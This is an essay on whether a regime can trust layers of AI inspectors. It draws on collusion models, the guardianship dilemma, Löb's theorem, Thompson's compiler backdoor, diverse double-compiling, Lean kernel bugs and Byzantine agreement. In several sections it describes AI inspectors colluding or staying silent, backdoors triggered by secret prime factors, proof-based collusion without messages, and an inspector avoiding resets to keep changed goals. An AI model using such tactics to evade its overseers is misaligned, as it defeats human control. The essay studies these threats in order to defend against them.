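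Someone also has to choose the tests and keep them secret. If each of the thousand delegates gets one order a month and 5 percent of those are secret orders to misbehave, the ruler must plant 50 faults a month. She might manage that herself with dice and a few trusted people. If she hands the job to an AI system, that system will know which faults are planted and, if disloyal, could tell the inspectors.

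### What silence is worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) made collusion between supervisors and the agents they monitor central to the theory of organisations. In the model, a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent and treats the agent according to the supervisor's report. The agent will therefore pay for a favourable report. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must offer him at least as much to reveal damaging information as the agent would offer him to hide it.

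This makes severe punishment expensive. If a report brings a delegate a penalty of 30, the ruler may have to pay the inspector 30 for it. She could cut the penalty to 10 and pay only 10, but that would deter the delegate less. Mishra's survey also concludes that the threat of collusion rules out some of the strongest incentives a principal could otherwise give an agent. It recommends giving the supervisor less room to distort his findings as well. Tax offices, for instance, can match records by computer, so that less depends on what one inspector writes.

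In Basu and colleagues' model, heavier fines help because they raise the bribes that lawbreakers pay, whereas in Tirole's they raise the price of an honest report. Both can be true, depending on what the ruler wants. If she only wants less crime, she may not care whether offenders pay a fine or a bribe. But if she wants to know which delegates are disloyal, large bribes don't help her, because they pay inspectors to keep quiet.

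*Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control* (Bac and Bag, 2005) models officials who sell licences to unqualified applicants and face penalties, such as dismissal or prison, that bring the government no money. An outside source, such as the press, sometimes detects bribery and never colludes with anyone. The government can do better by letting its supervisor keep what he extorts from the officials he catches, since this motivates him without costing it anything. It may even prefer a dishonest supervisor to an honest one. The argument is reasonable for bad licences, where any reduction in corruption helps, but a ruler could hardly accept it for plots against her life, since a single bribe to keep a supervisor quiet might get her killed.

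Rewarding inspectors for damaging reports also creates a risk of extortion, because they can threaten to accuse innocent delegates. Mishra sees a basic conflict between preventing collusion and preventing extortion. A reward large enough to outbid a guilty delegate's bribe also makes false accusations attractive. Rahman's contract avoids this by rewarding accuracy, but only when the ruler already knows the answer.

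### Guards who can refuse the penalty

In all these models, the ruler can fine an inspector, dismiss him or withhold his pay. But an inspector with enough force can stop her from doing so, and penalties won't deter him if he expects to take power himself. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her, but weakening him may leave her unprotected.

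*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong enemy gives an army a reason to stay loyal, because an army that overthrows the ruler still has to defeat that enemy. The paper rejects the usual conclusion that a ruler with a dangerous enemy must accept a higher risk of a coup because she needs a stronger army.

Suppose a general values ruling the country at 100 and his present post at 40, and a coup would succeed 70 percent of the time. If there is no enemy, a coup is worth 70 to him and staying loyal is worth 40, so he attempts a coup. Now suppose the country faces an enemy. A loyal army would defeat it 90 percent of the time, but an army weakened by a coup would defeat it only 40 percent of the time. Staying loyal is then worth 36 and a coup 28, so he stays loyal.

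On this account, the danger comes from uncertainty about the enemy. A ruler who thinks the threat is greater than her generals know it to be will overestimate their reasons for loyalty, and may also give them a large army. The problem is worse when the guards are also her source of information about the threat, as Sejanus was for Tiberius on Capri. A disloyal inspector has reason to exaggerate the danger from others.

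Finnveden and colleagues count the absence of rivals as an advantage for a regime, because it gives the regime time to study its AI systems. McMahon and Slantchev's argument about armies implies that it also removes one of the guards' reasons not to attempt a coup. The regime could compensate by keeping a smaller guard, though it would still need enough force to control its own population.

An inspector needs no weapons, so a ruler may try to avoid the dilemma by keeping inspection separate from force, but this is harder when inspectors can reset the delegates they inspect. An AI inspector that can restore a hundred armed drones to an earlier state might also be able to set them to a state it chooses, and would then command them. One system should therefore probably recommend resets and another carry them out, though the two might collude.

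### Paying an inspector that can be copied and reset

A reward or penalty works only on an inspector that wants something and lasts long enough to be affected. Mishra's survey explains that high wages can deter bribery because an official who is caught loses a good job. An AI inspector that the regime resets every night has no job to lose in that sense, and the reset is not a penalty if honest inspectors are reset too. A bonus can influence such an inspector only if the inspector can use it before the reset or cares about something that continues afterward.

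Copying weakens rewards and penalties in a different way. Suppose the ruler's ten inspectors are copies that share some goal for the world. Each wants the goal achieved and may not care which copy gets the reward, so the ruler can't easily make them compete. Deleting one that has lied also does little to set back the goal, because the other nine continue to pursue it.

The reward she could offer an inspector depends on what it wants. An inspector that already shares her goals needs no reward, and one that is secretly loyal to her rival would respond only to a reward that helps the rival, which defeats the purpose. Rewards are most promising for a system with some fairly harmless wish of its own, such as more computing time or the preservation of its current state. But she would have to learn about this wish from the system itself or from another inspector. The system would also have to believe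 her promise, although she could break it and erase any memory of it.

The ruler can instead keep Rahman's planted faults, drop his wages, and select inspectors by their results. She can start the same saved inspector a hundred times with a different planted fault each time, and it will not remember the other runs. A human inspector would gradually learn what the tests look like and how often they come. If the saved inspector misses one fault in twenty, a hundred such tests have a 99.4 percent chance of exposing at least one miss. She can then discard that version and try another, or train it with numerical rewards that make accurate reports more likely. Neither method requires the inspector to want a reward. But she can select only against faults she can plant, and she still cannot plant a real coup.

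## Whether the chain must end in trust nobody has checked

The economic models all kept somebody honest at the end of the chain, such as a court that imposes the fines or a ruler who keeps her test orders secret. A pessimist would expect this and argue that no arrangement of inspectors can avoid it. He could put the argument like this:

1. A ruler has good reason to trust an inspector only if another inspector has checked it.
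2. That check counts only if she has good reason to trust the inspector that made it.
3. She has only finitely many inspectors.
4. Inspectors that check one another in a circle give her no good reason to trust any of them.
5. Therefore she has no good reason to trust any inspector.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If she could trust one inspector, there would have to be a second behind it that she could also trust, a third behind that, and so on. With a finite number of inspectors, the chain would eventually return to one already in it, which premise 4 rules out. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. The third is clearly true, but the other three are open to doubt.

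### An old argument about proof

The argument is ancient, although it used to be about beliefs. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written in the second or third century, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes" that sceptics used to make people suspend judgement. Three of them together challenge anyone who claims to have proved something. His proof "needs a further proof, and this again another", so he must go on for ever, argue in a circle, or stop at something he merely assumes.

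A ruler can't respond by suspending judgement, as a sceptic can. A thousand delegates keep running the ports and the drones while she makes up her mind about the inspectors, and leaving them switched on amounts to trusting them.

Modern philosophers have defended all three ways out, and each matches a way of arranging inspectors. Infinitists accept the endless chain, which is layered inspection with no top. Coherentists accept something like the circle, which is mutual inspection. Foundationalists think it is reasonable to stop somewhere, at what a regime would call its root of trust. Rotating inspection changes who checks whom but not where the checking stops, so it isn't a fourth way out.

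### Going on for ever

Aristotle objected that a finite mind cannot go through infinitely many reasons, and similarly, a ruler cannot pay for infinitely many inspectors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists accept that every chain of reasons people actually give ends. But they hold that every reason is open to fair challenge, and that a person who faces such a challenge owes a further reason. They also hold that a reason can strengthen a belief before anyone has supported the reason itself.

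For a ruler, this would mean being able to add a check wherever a serious doubt arises, without having to build all the other layers of inspection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar for testing AI systems, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones if the results look worrying.

Infinitists also seem right that a check can be useful before anybody has checked the checker. Suppose the ruler thinks a delegate is 90 percent likely to be loyal and its inspector is 70 percent likely to be honest. An honest inspector always reports correctly, and a dishonest one always reports that the delegate is loyal. In 100 such cases, the ruler would expect to hear 93 good reports, 3 of them about disloyal delegates. A good report therefore cuts her doubt about the delegate from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The pessimist's second premise is wrong to treat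 trust as all or nothing.

But the ruler needs some basis for the figure of 70 percent, and she can't keep adding inspectors to provide it. Infinitists point out that people have an endless supply of justified beliefs, such as that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on. Inspectors are scarcer because somebody has to build each one, and in a fully automated regime the builders are among the systems she is worried about.

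### Checking in a circle

Few philosophers defend plain circular reasoning, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. Most coherentists argue instead that beliefs gain support as a set, from how well they fit together. A ruler might reason the same way about ten inspectors that check one another, since agreement among ten separate reports would be surprising if most were false.

This is good reasoning if the reports could easily have disagreed. A detective is right to be impressed when witnesses who have never met tell the same story. But witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand will be just as consistent, and ten inspectors with the same defect will also agree. Hurwicz's circle of three guards had the same weakness.

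The ruler therefore needs some reason besides her inspectors' agreement to think that they are independent. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has asked whether this kind of coherentism is really foundationalism in disguise. It seems to be in the case of inspectors, whether or not it is for beliefs. The pessimist's fourth premise holds for a closed circle of inspectors, but not if the ruler has separate grounds for thinking its members independent.

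### Stopping at a foundation

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Someone with a headache, for example, does not infer it from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* bases its regress argument for this view on the principle that, to believe one thing because of another, a person needs good reason to believe the second and good reason to think it makes the first likely. A palm reader who predicts that Fred will die soon because his "lifeline" is short may be right about the line but has no reason to connect it with how long Fred will live.

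The pessimist's premises leave out the palm reader's mistake, which an inspector makes by honestly reporting the result of a worthless test. When an inspector reports that a delegate has passed a test, the ruler needs reason to think both that the report is honest and that loyal delegates pass the test more often than disloyal ones. Each requirement can start its own regress, so the pessimist could have argued that the ruler's problem is even worse.

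Many philosophers think the requirement about the connection is too strict, because it confuses having a good reason with being able to show that one has it. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, go further and hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it, even if he has never checked the process. A ruler with a reliable inspector could then trust it straight away, and the regress would never start.

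In Keith Lehrer's well-known objection, a man called Truetemp has a chip in his head that he doesn't know about, and it gives him very accurate beliefs about the temperature. He believes, correctly, that it is 47 degrees, but he has never checked these beliefs against a thermometer. Most people feel that his belief is not justified. A ruler who found a perfect inspector in a box and obeyed it without checking it would be in the same position. It would serve her well, but she would have obeyed a disloyal one just as readily.

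In another example, from Jack Lyons, a device in someone's head picks complicated theorems of logic at random and makes him believe them. All these beliefs are true, because theorems are, but none of them is based on evidence. An inspector that reports every delegate as loyal without looking is reliable in the same way, as long as every delegate happens to be loyal.

In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan judges such theories partly by whether they make justification too easy or too hard to get. The pessimist's first premise makes it too hard, while reliabilism makes it too easy, at least for a ruler who has to choose her inspectors before she knows how they will perform.

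### Unchecked trust and ungrounded trust

In the first premise, the pessimist treats unchecked and ungrounded trust as the same. Trust in an inspector is unchecked if no other inspector has examined that inspector, and ungrounded if nothing supports the trust. No one inspects the first inspector in a chain, so trust in it is unchecked, but the way it was made, its record or its simplicity may still support that trust.

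The ruler may know how engineers made the inspector. Perhaps she chose several engineers who disliked one another, and they trained it on data they could all examine, before it had any power to protect itself. Origins also seem to affect people's judgements in the philosophers' examples. Lyons argues that a clairvoyant who has never checked his visions can still have justified beliefs if his species evolved organs for clairvoyance.

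The inspector may also have a good record of finding planted faults, at least of the sorts the ruler can plant. But that record must not come from the inspector's own reports. If the ruler believes its report that a delegate is loyal, and then counts that report as another correct answer, she can give the inspector a perfect record without learning whether it is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge.

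A simpler inspector is easier to trust, because it leaves less room to hide anything, but it can also find less. A ruler with some training could read a twenty-line program that compares two files and reports any difference. She could use it to check whether a saved copy of an AI system has changed since last year, but not whether the copy was loyal last year.

The pessimist may reply that these are only more checks, made by the ruler and her engineers, and ask who checks them. He is right that the chain ends in something unchecked, because the ruler has to rely on her own eyes, memory and reasoning. But so does everyone who believes anything, including the pessimist when he works out what follows from his premises. Unchecked trust may still be well or badly supported, and a ruler can improve its support.

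### What a system can prove about itself

An AI ruler might hope to replace this kind of evidence with mathematical proof that its inspectors are sound. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such a proof could achieve. The theorem applies to formal systems (fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving things) that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

Suppose such a system can prove, for some statement p, that "if p is provable, then p is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove p itself. The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if S is provable, then p is true", which logicians can build by a standard method.

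1. If S is provable, the system can check the proof and so prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives it a proof of p.
2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then p is provable".
3. By assumption, it can also prove "if p is provable, then p is true". Together, these give "if S is provable, then p is true".
4. But that sentence is S, so the system has now proved S.
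5. It can check this proof too, which shows that S is provable, and p follows.

Now let p be "0 = 1". If a system could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A system that could prove the modest-sounding claim "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. Real computers search only for proofs up to some length, and the paper proves a version of the theorem that applies to such searches once the limit is high enough.

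Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that acts only when it can prove the action meets its goal, and that wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, a consistent agent can't prove this. The reference page *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, calls this the Löbian obstacle.

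An AI ruler that wants to certify an inspector faces the same obstacle. Suppose both accept only proofs from the same axioms. The ruler can prove "if the inspector can prove that delegate 40 is safe, then delegate 40 is safe" only if it can also prove on its own that delegate 40 is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

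The easiest way round this is for the inspector to hand over the whole proof with its verdict. The ruler can then check each line without trusting whoever wrote it, and checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. The ruler could also use stronger axioms than its inspectors, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But proving the ruler's own axioms sound would take a still stronger system, which brings back the regress. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

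### Probability instead of proof

Later work asks for less than proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it has more time to think. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must be good enough that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They call anything that meets this standard a logical inductor, and prove that it trusts its future self in roughly this sense:

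now(φ, given that later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a statement, and "now" and "later" are the probabilities the logical inductor gives φ today and on some future day. For example, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95 percent, the inductor already gives φ a probability of at least about 95 percent.

Self-reference does less damage here because these are probabilities. Take the statement "tomorrow at ten you will give this statement a probability below 80 percent". A reasoner certain that it is true, or certain that it is false, would be wrong. Once a logical inductor has learned how such statements work, its probability settles so close to 80 percent that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, notes that the self-trust result gives the present self only limited precision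 about its future probabilities. Without that limit, such statements would break the result.

A logical inductor also learns to be almost sure that any particular computation will not find a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, though it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. A ruler could similarly be confident in each of an inspector's verdicts without proof that the inspector is always right.

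These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. They point out that a logical inductor would still count as one if somebody ruined all its beliefs on the 23rd day, because their standard allows any finite number of bad days. But one bad day may be enough to overthrow a ruler. The result also concerns whether beliefs are accurate, while a ruler mainly needs to know what her inspectors want.

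*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that would estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. It suggests that these programs could plausibly trust themselves, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them. But it grants that nobody can properly investigate this without a much clearer picture of how the programs would work.

For most rulers, the limit on self-trust matters less than it seems. Nobody knows how to state the loyalty of a large neural network as a mathematical claim, let alone prove it, so Löb's theorem rules out a proof that rulers had little prospect of getting anyway. The theorem doesn't weaken evidence about how an inspector was built or how it has behaved.

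### A human ruler and an AI ruler

A human ruler can't read her delegates' internals. She may also be unable to follow reports about them, if the evidence fills a million pages or uses concepts she doesn't have. She then depends on an AI system to tell her what a test found and what the result means. She can directly vouch only for inspectors that are simple enough for her to understand, or whose successes she can see for herself. But she didn't go through the training that her AI systems did, so she might notice something that a fault in that training makes all of them miss.

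An AI ruler whose inspectors are its own copies can follow their reasoning, and it has a fairly good idea of what a recent copy wants. If they all want the same thing for the world, such as for a certain law to last for ever, they have little reason to deceive one another about it. That could be a stronger bond than kinship was for Saddam Hussein. But if the ruler wants to be in charge itself, each copy wants that for itself too, so by making ten inspectors the ruler would have made ten rivals as able as it is.

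Copies are also of little use for detecting faults in the ruler. If a mistake in training gave the ruler a slightly wrong idea of the regime's founding rules, its copies will apply the same idea when they inspect the ruler and one another, and will miss the error.

### How far AI inspectors differ from praetorians

The history of human guards may be a poor guide to AI inspectors, because many of the motives that turned those guards against their rulers could be missing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people almost always have desires of their own, such as survival, status or sex, whereas designers who understood AI well enough could build systems that pursue the intended goal more single-mindedly. An AI inspector also has no children to put in power, and if the ruler is a stored mind that never dies, nobody needs to succeed it.

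A ruler could also study an AI inspector far more closely than any emperor could study a prefect. Finnveden and colleagues imagine trying to discover a person's motives with an unlimited supply of digital copies of him. Testers could hold thousands of separate conversations, put some copies under stress, drug others and leave some in various surroundings for years, while software monitored their brains for signs of lying. Sejanus probably could not have hidden a plot from such tests. Testers might even be able to change an AI system's beliefs and see what it would do if it were convinced that nobody was testing it.

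The cost of having a human-level AI system analyse all of its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might be bearable. Using what they admit are made-up numbers, Finnveden and colleagues estimate that it would be within a factor of a hundred or so of the cost of training the system, but they don't know whether it would be higher or lower. This is a very rough guess, and someone could understand each part of a network without seeing what the whole is aiming at.

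Tests can still miss a hidden loyalty that only activates on a signal the testers can't produce. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a signal that requires factorising a huge number. Multiplying two very large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. A traitor could build a system that obeys whoever supplies the two primes, and the testers could run a billion simulations without supplying them. One remedy is to supervise the system closely whenever it receives an input clearly unlike any earlier one. Another is to search its internals for the mechanism, though this works only if the systems doing the search actually try to find it.

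Transparency can also help inspectors collude. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that reads another player's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. By the limited-length version of Löb's theorem, two copies of this program will both find a proof if they can search long enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. They then cooperate without exchanging a message. Two inspectors could collude in this way if cooperating meant keeping quiet about each other's disloyalty. Current AI systems don't make decisions by searching for proofs, so the danger is theoretical for now. Still, a ruler might do well to read her inspectors' internals without letting them read one another's.

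AI inspectors may be no safer than praetorians, mainly because copies share defects. Human guards differ in their families, grievances and nerve, so a plotter has to win them over one at a time, and any of them may talk. Zhang Yong denounced Liu Jin because he had come to hate a man who had risen beside him. If one of ten identical copies would join a plot in a given situation, the others probably would too, so there may be no one to denounce it. A regime run by copies might therefore suffer fewer betrayals than Rome did, but each betrayal would be more complete.

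Some dangers come with the inspector's post, whether a person or an AI holds it. An AI inspector that controls what the ruler hears can mislead her even if it has no family and no interest in money. It may also have something like a human inspector's fear of dismissal, because if its goals have changed, it could expect a reset to stop it from pursuing them.

The advantages of AI inspectors seem to help against gradual change, since a ruler can compare today's inspector with last year's copy and test both. They help much less against a fault in the original, which every copy inherits and may overlook in the others. The best time to look for such a fault is before anyone copies the system, while people or unrelated AI systems can still examine it and it has no power to interfere. A ruler who inherits a regime already run by copies has missed that chance and would need to compare them with a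 person or an unrelated AI system.

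## How computing ends chains of checks

Programmers met the regress decades ago, because they use programs to build and check other programs. They too still have to trust something unchecked, but they have found ways to reduce how much they must trust, and to combine several components so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

### A compiler that corrupts its successors

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into an executable, the string of ones and zeros that the computer runs and that almost nobody can read. The compiler is itself an executable, and its makers usually produce a new version by running an older one on the new version's source code.

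In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had exploited this. He altered a compiler so that it made the Unix login program accept a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still contain them.

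A user could read every line of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. Recompiling both would not help, because she would be using the corrupted compiler to do it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". The compiler was only his example, and he thought the same trick would work in hardware, where it would be even harder to detect.

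*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* collects later cases. In 2015, for instance, attackers persuaded programmers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's development tools, which by one estimate put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Thompson's compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. His colleagues noticed the growth, but he was never sure they understood the cause.

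AI systems that help build their successors could pass on a hidden loyalty in the same way, as they do in Forethought's story of the company head. An inspector could read the whole training plan and find nothing wrong with it, because the corruption is in the system that carries out the plan.

### Checking one compiler with another

For a long time nobody had a good defence. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his doctoral dissertation, works out an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. Suppose we doubt a compiler, A, and have the source code that supposedly describes it. We also need another compiler, T, that understands the same programming language. In the simplest case, where A's makers produced it by running A on its own source code, the test has three steps:

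1. Run T on A's source code, and call the result X.
2. Run X on A's source code, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will look nothing like A, because T translates differently. But if T is sound, X does whatever A's source code describes. (Two compilers will turn a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different executables, but both will print 4.) If A is sound, it also does what its source code describes, so running either X or A on the same text should give the same output. Y should therefore match A exactly. If A contains a secret change missing from the source code, Y will lack that change and the comparison will fail.

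Wheeler formally proved that the test works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which the test exposed.

The test assumes that the computer, the comparison program and the copies of the source code are sound, at least while it runs. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so people still have to read the source code in case it is malicious. Above all, T must not share A's corruption. T may be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this test.

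Wheeler argues that using T for everything, even if T is trustworthy, would only move the problem, because an attacker would then need to corrupt T alone, rather than both A and the T that checks it. The defender also has an advantage because he can write T himself, keep it secret, or choose it after the attack has happened.

Wheeler knew of one use of his method outside his own work, on a small compiler called GNU Mes. Its developers rebuilt it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and later with an unrelated compiler. They got the same executable every time. Wheeler was pleased, but he thought the result added only limited confidence because the checking systems were so alike.

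In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange with Wheeler, the security researcher Gadi Evron (2009) pointed out that the chain of trust can continue far beyond the compiler until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to cover many of those other components. This extends the test but doesn't end the chain. Chips, for example, are hard to compare, unlike files, and their makers often have no legal right to know everything that is on them.

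A ruler would like to run a similar test on an AI delegate. Its "source code" would be the training data and the training program, and its "executable" would be the numbers that training produced. If she could repeat the training exactly on unrelated computers, a match would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the result. But reading the training data wouldn't reveal the trained system's goals in the way that reading a compiler's source code reveals what the compiler will do. The test would therefore guard against tampering during or after training, but the training data and program would remain in doubt, particularly if another AI system had written some of the data.

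### Proof checkers short enough to read

Mathematicians have reduced what they must trust much further than compiler writers have. A formal proof is a list of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it requires only the rules. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write such proofs, and its kernel is the part that checks each step. The rest of the program can be large and contain many mistakes, because the kernel will reject a bad proof wherever it came from.

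The kernel of HOL Light, one of these assistants, has about 430 lines. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) credits the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn with the idea that a checker should be short enough to check by hand. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) shows how much can depend on so little code. It describes an enormous project that used HOL Light and another assistant, Isabelle, to prove that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. A third system checked the main statement again.

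According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), mathematicians have also used HOL Light to verify its own kernel, including the code, after adding an extra axiom. They needed something extra because, as Löb's theorem implies, a consistent system can't prove its own soundness. Two other proof assistants then verified the result. Users must still trust the axiom, the hardware and the people who read the 430 lines, but that is much easier than trusting a large program of unknown origin.

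Other kernels are bigger. The kernel of Lean, a proof assistant popular with companies that build AI mathematicians, has several thousand lines. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other users how many lines they have to trust. He left the program that displays Lean's results on screen out of the count, although he noted that a dangerous bug there could also deceive people.

Lean's developers encourage people to write independent kernels. In a presentation (Lean, 2026), they list kernels in several programming languages and argue that disagreements between them reveal bugs that no single kernel would catch. Running them takes little time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs each kernel on the main library of mathematics written in Lean, which is 112 million lines in the format the kernels read. The fastest takes 63 seconds.

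Two kernel bugs tested this arrangement in July 2026. According to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July, a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from dishonest sources. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a different bug in the kernel, so it was not a real disproof. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another researcher reduced the trick to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers issued a fix an hour later.

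This time the recommended procedure would not have helped. Lean's independent kernel, nanoda, lacked the main kernel's bug but had an unrelated one that someone had only just reported. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. In another case that Lean describes, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the main kernel. So two checkers can fail together because they share a defect, or because an attacker finds a defect in each. Independent checkers protect much better against accidents than against an attacker who can study them all.

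*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that such bugs tend to survive in places nobody tested because the developer had never thought of the error. The published version (Carneiro, 2026) describes proving parts of a kernel correct, which exposed one more bug. Still, a proof checker is a far better root of trust than any inspector in the earlier cases, because anyone can rerun it and a short example is enough to convince everyone that it failed.

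Nobody has yet produced such a proof of loyalty, because nobody knows how to state exactly what loyalty is, whereas anyone can read the Kepler conjecture and see what its proof establishes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease faced an easier version of this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't attempt the precise definition of a bad plan that this required.

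A definition of loyalty would also have to account for the delegate's surroundings. Sending a grain ship to a particular port may be loyal or treacherous, depending on who is waiting there.

The ruler can instead ask for proofs about a delegate's work. If a delegate writes software for a port and proves that the software never sends two ships to the same berth, the ruler can rely on that proof even if the delegate is a traitor. But a traitor will look for whatever her specification left out, and most of what delegates do for a regime, such as negotiating with neighbours, has no specification.

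### Why three inspectors fail and four succeed

Lamport and colleagues set aside the question of what a bad plan is and asked how loyal parties can at least agree. In their problem, several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends the others an order. All the loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. Traitors may lie to anyone and may work together.

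The ruler's inspectors face the same problem when they inspect one another and have no chief. Suppose there are three inspectors, one of whom may be a traitor. Inspector 1 examines a delegate and tells inspectors 2 and 3 either to reset it or to keep it running. Inspectors 2 and 3 then tell each other what they heard.

- If inspector 3 is the traitor, inspector 1 tells both of the others "reset", but inspector 3 claims to have heard "keep".
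- If inspector 1 is the traitor, it tells inspector 2 "reset" and inspector 3 "keep", and inspector 3 truthfully reports "keep".

Inspector 2 hears "reset" from inspector 1 and "keep" from inspector 3 in both situations, so it can't tell the situations apart. It has to obey inspector 1 in case inspector 1 is loyal. By the same reasoning, inspector 3 has to obey inspector 1 when it hears "keep" from inspector 1 and "reset" from inspector 2. So if inspector 1 is the traitor, one loyal inspector resets the delegate while the other keeps it running. No procedure can prevent this, however many messages the three exchange.

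With four inspectors, each receiver passes on what it heard from inspector 1 and then follows the majority of the three reports it has.

| The traitor | Inspector 1 tells the others | Reports each loyal receiver has | They all decide to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 4 | reset, reset, reset | reset, reset, and whatever inspector 4 claims | reset |
| Inspector 1 | reset, keep, keep | reset, keep, keep | keep |

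In general, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members, so the ruler's ten inspectors could cope with three traitors but not four. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If nine inspectors could cope with three traitors, three inspectors could each play the parts of three of the nine and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport credits Shostak with the solution for a group of four and Pease with extending it to larger groups.

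With ten inspectors, up to three of them traitors, the original method can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to reach a single verdict. Settling for rough agreement, for example on a risk score instead of a yes or no, doesn't help, because Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies. The messages also give inspectors many chances to collude, so this remedy conflicts with the advice to keep them apart.

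Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If inspector 1 signs "reset" for one colleague and "keep" for another, the colleagues can compare the two messages and see that inspector 1 is a traitor. Loyal inspectors can then reach agreement however many traitors there are. But this depends on the signatures being secure. If ten copies of one AI system run on the same machines, the ruler needs good reason to think that one copy can't access another's secret key.

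A ruler who trusts her own counting can avoid much of this. If every inspector examines the delegate and reports directly to her, she can follow the majority, which will be right if at least six of the ten are loyal and judge correctly. The stricter bound is needed when there is no trusted person at the top.

Inspectors can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system in which a broken radar may supply meaningless readings. Their method can ensure only that all the working computers use the same reading, so they recommend having several radars as well. Similarly, if a disloyal delegate fools inspector 1, the other loyal inspectors will agree to keep the delegate running. Having all ten inspectors examine it helps only if most of them detect its disloyalty.

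The bound resolves the question left open by Hurwicz's circle of guards only if the ruler can limit the number of traitors. Ten copies of one AI system might all be loyal on an ordinary day and then all turn traitor when a hidden signal arrives.

### What copies miss together

Engineers have long protected machines by adding spare parts, which greatly reduces the chance that they all fail if their failures are independent. Similarly, if each inspector misses 10 percent of betrayals and any one of them can raise the alarm, three independent inspectors will all miss the same betrayal only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

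Now suppose that a tenth of each inspector's misses come from a defect they all share (a common-cause failure). Of 1,000 betrayals, every inspector misses the same 10. Each also misses 90 of the other 990, or one in eleven, for unrelated reasons. Three inspectors will all miss about 0.7 of those 990 (990 ÷ 11³). In total, nearly 11 of the 1,000 betrayals get past all three, more than ten times as many as would get past three independent inspectors.

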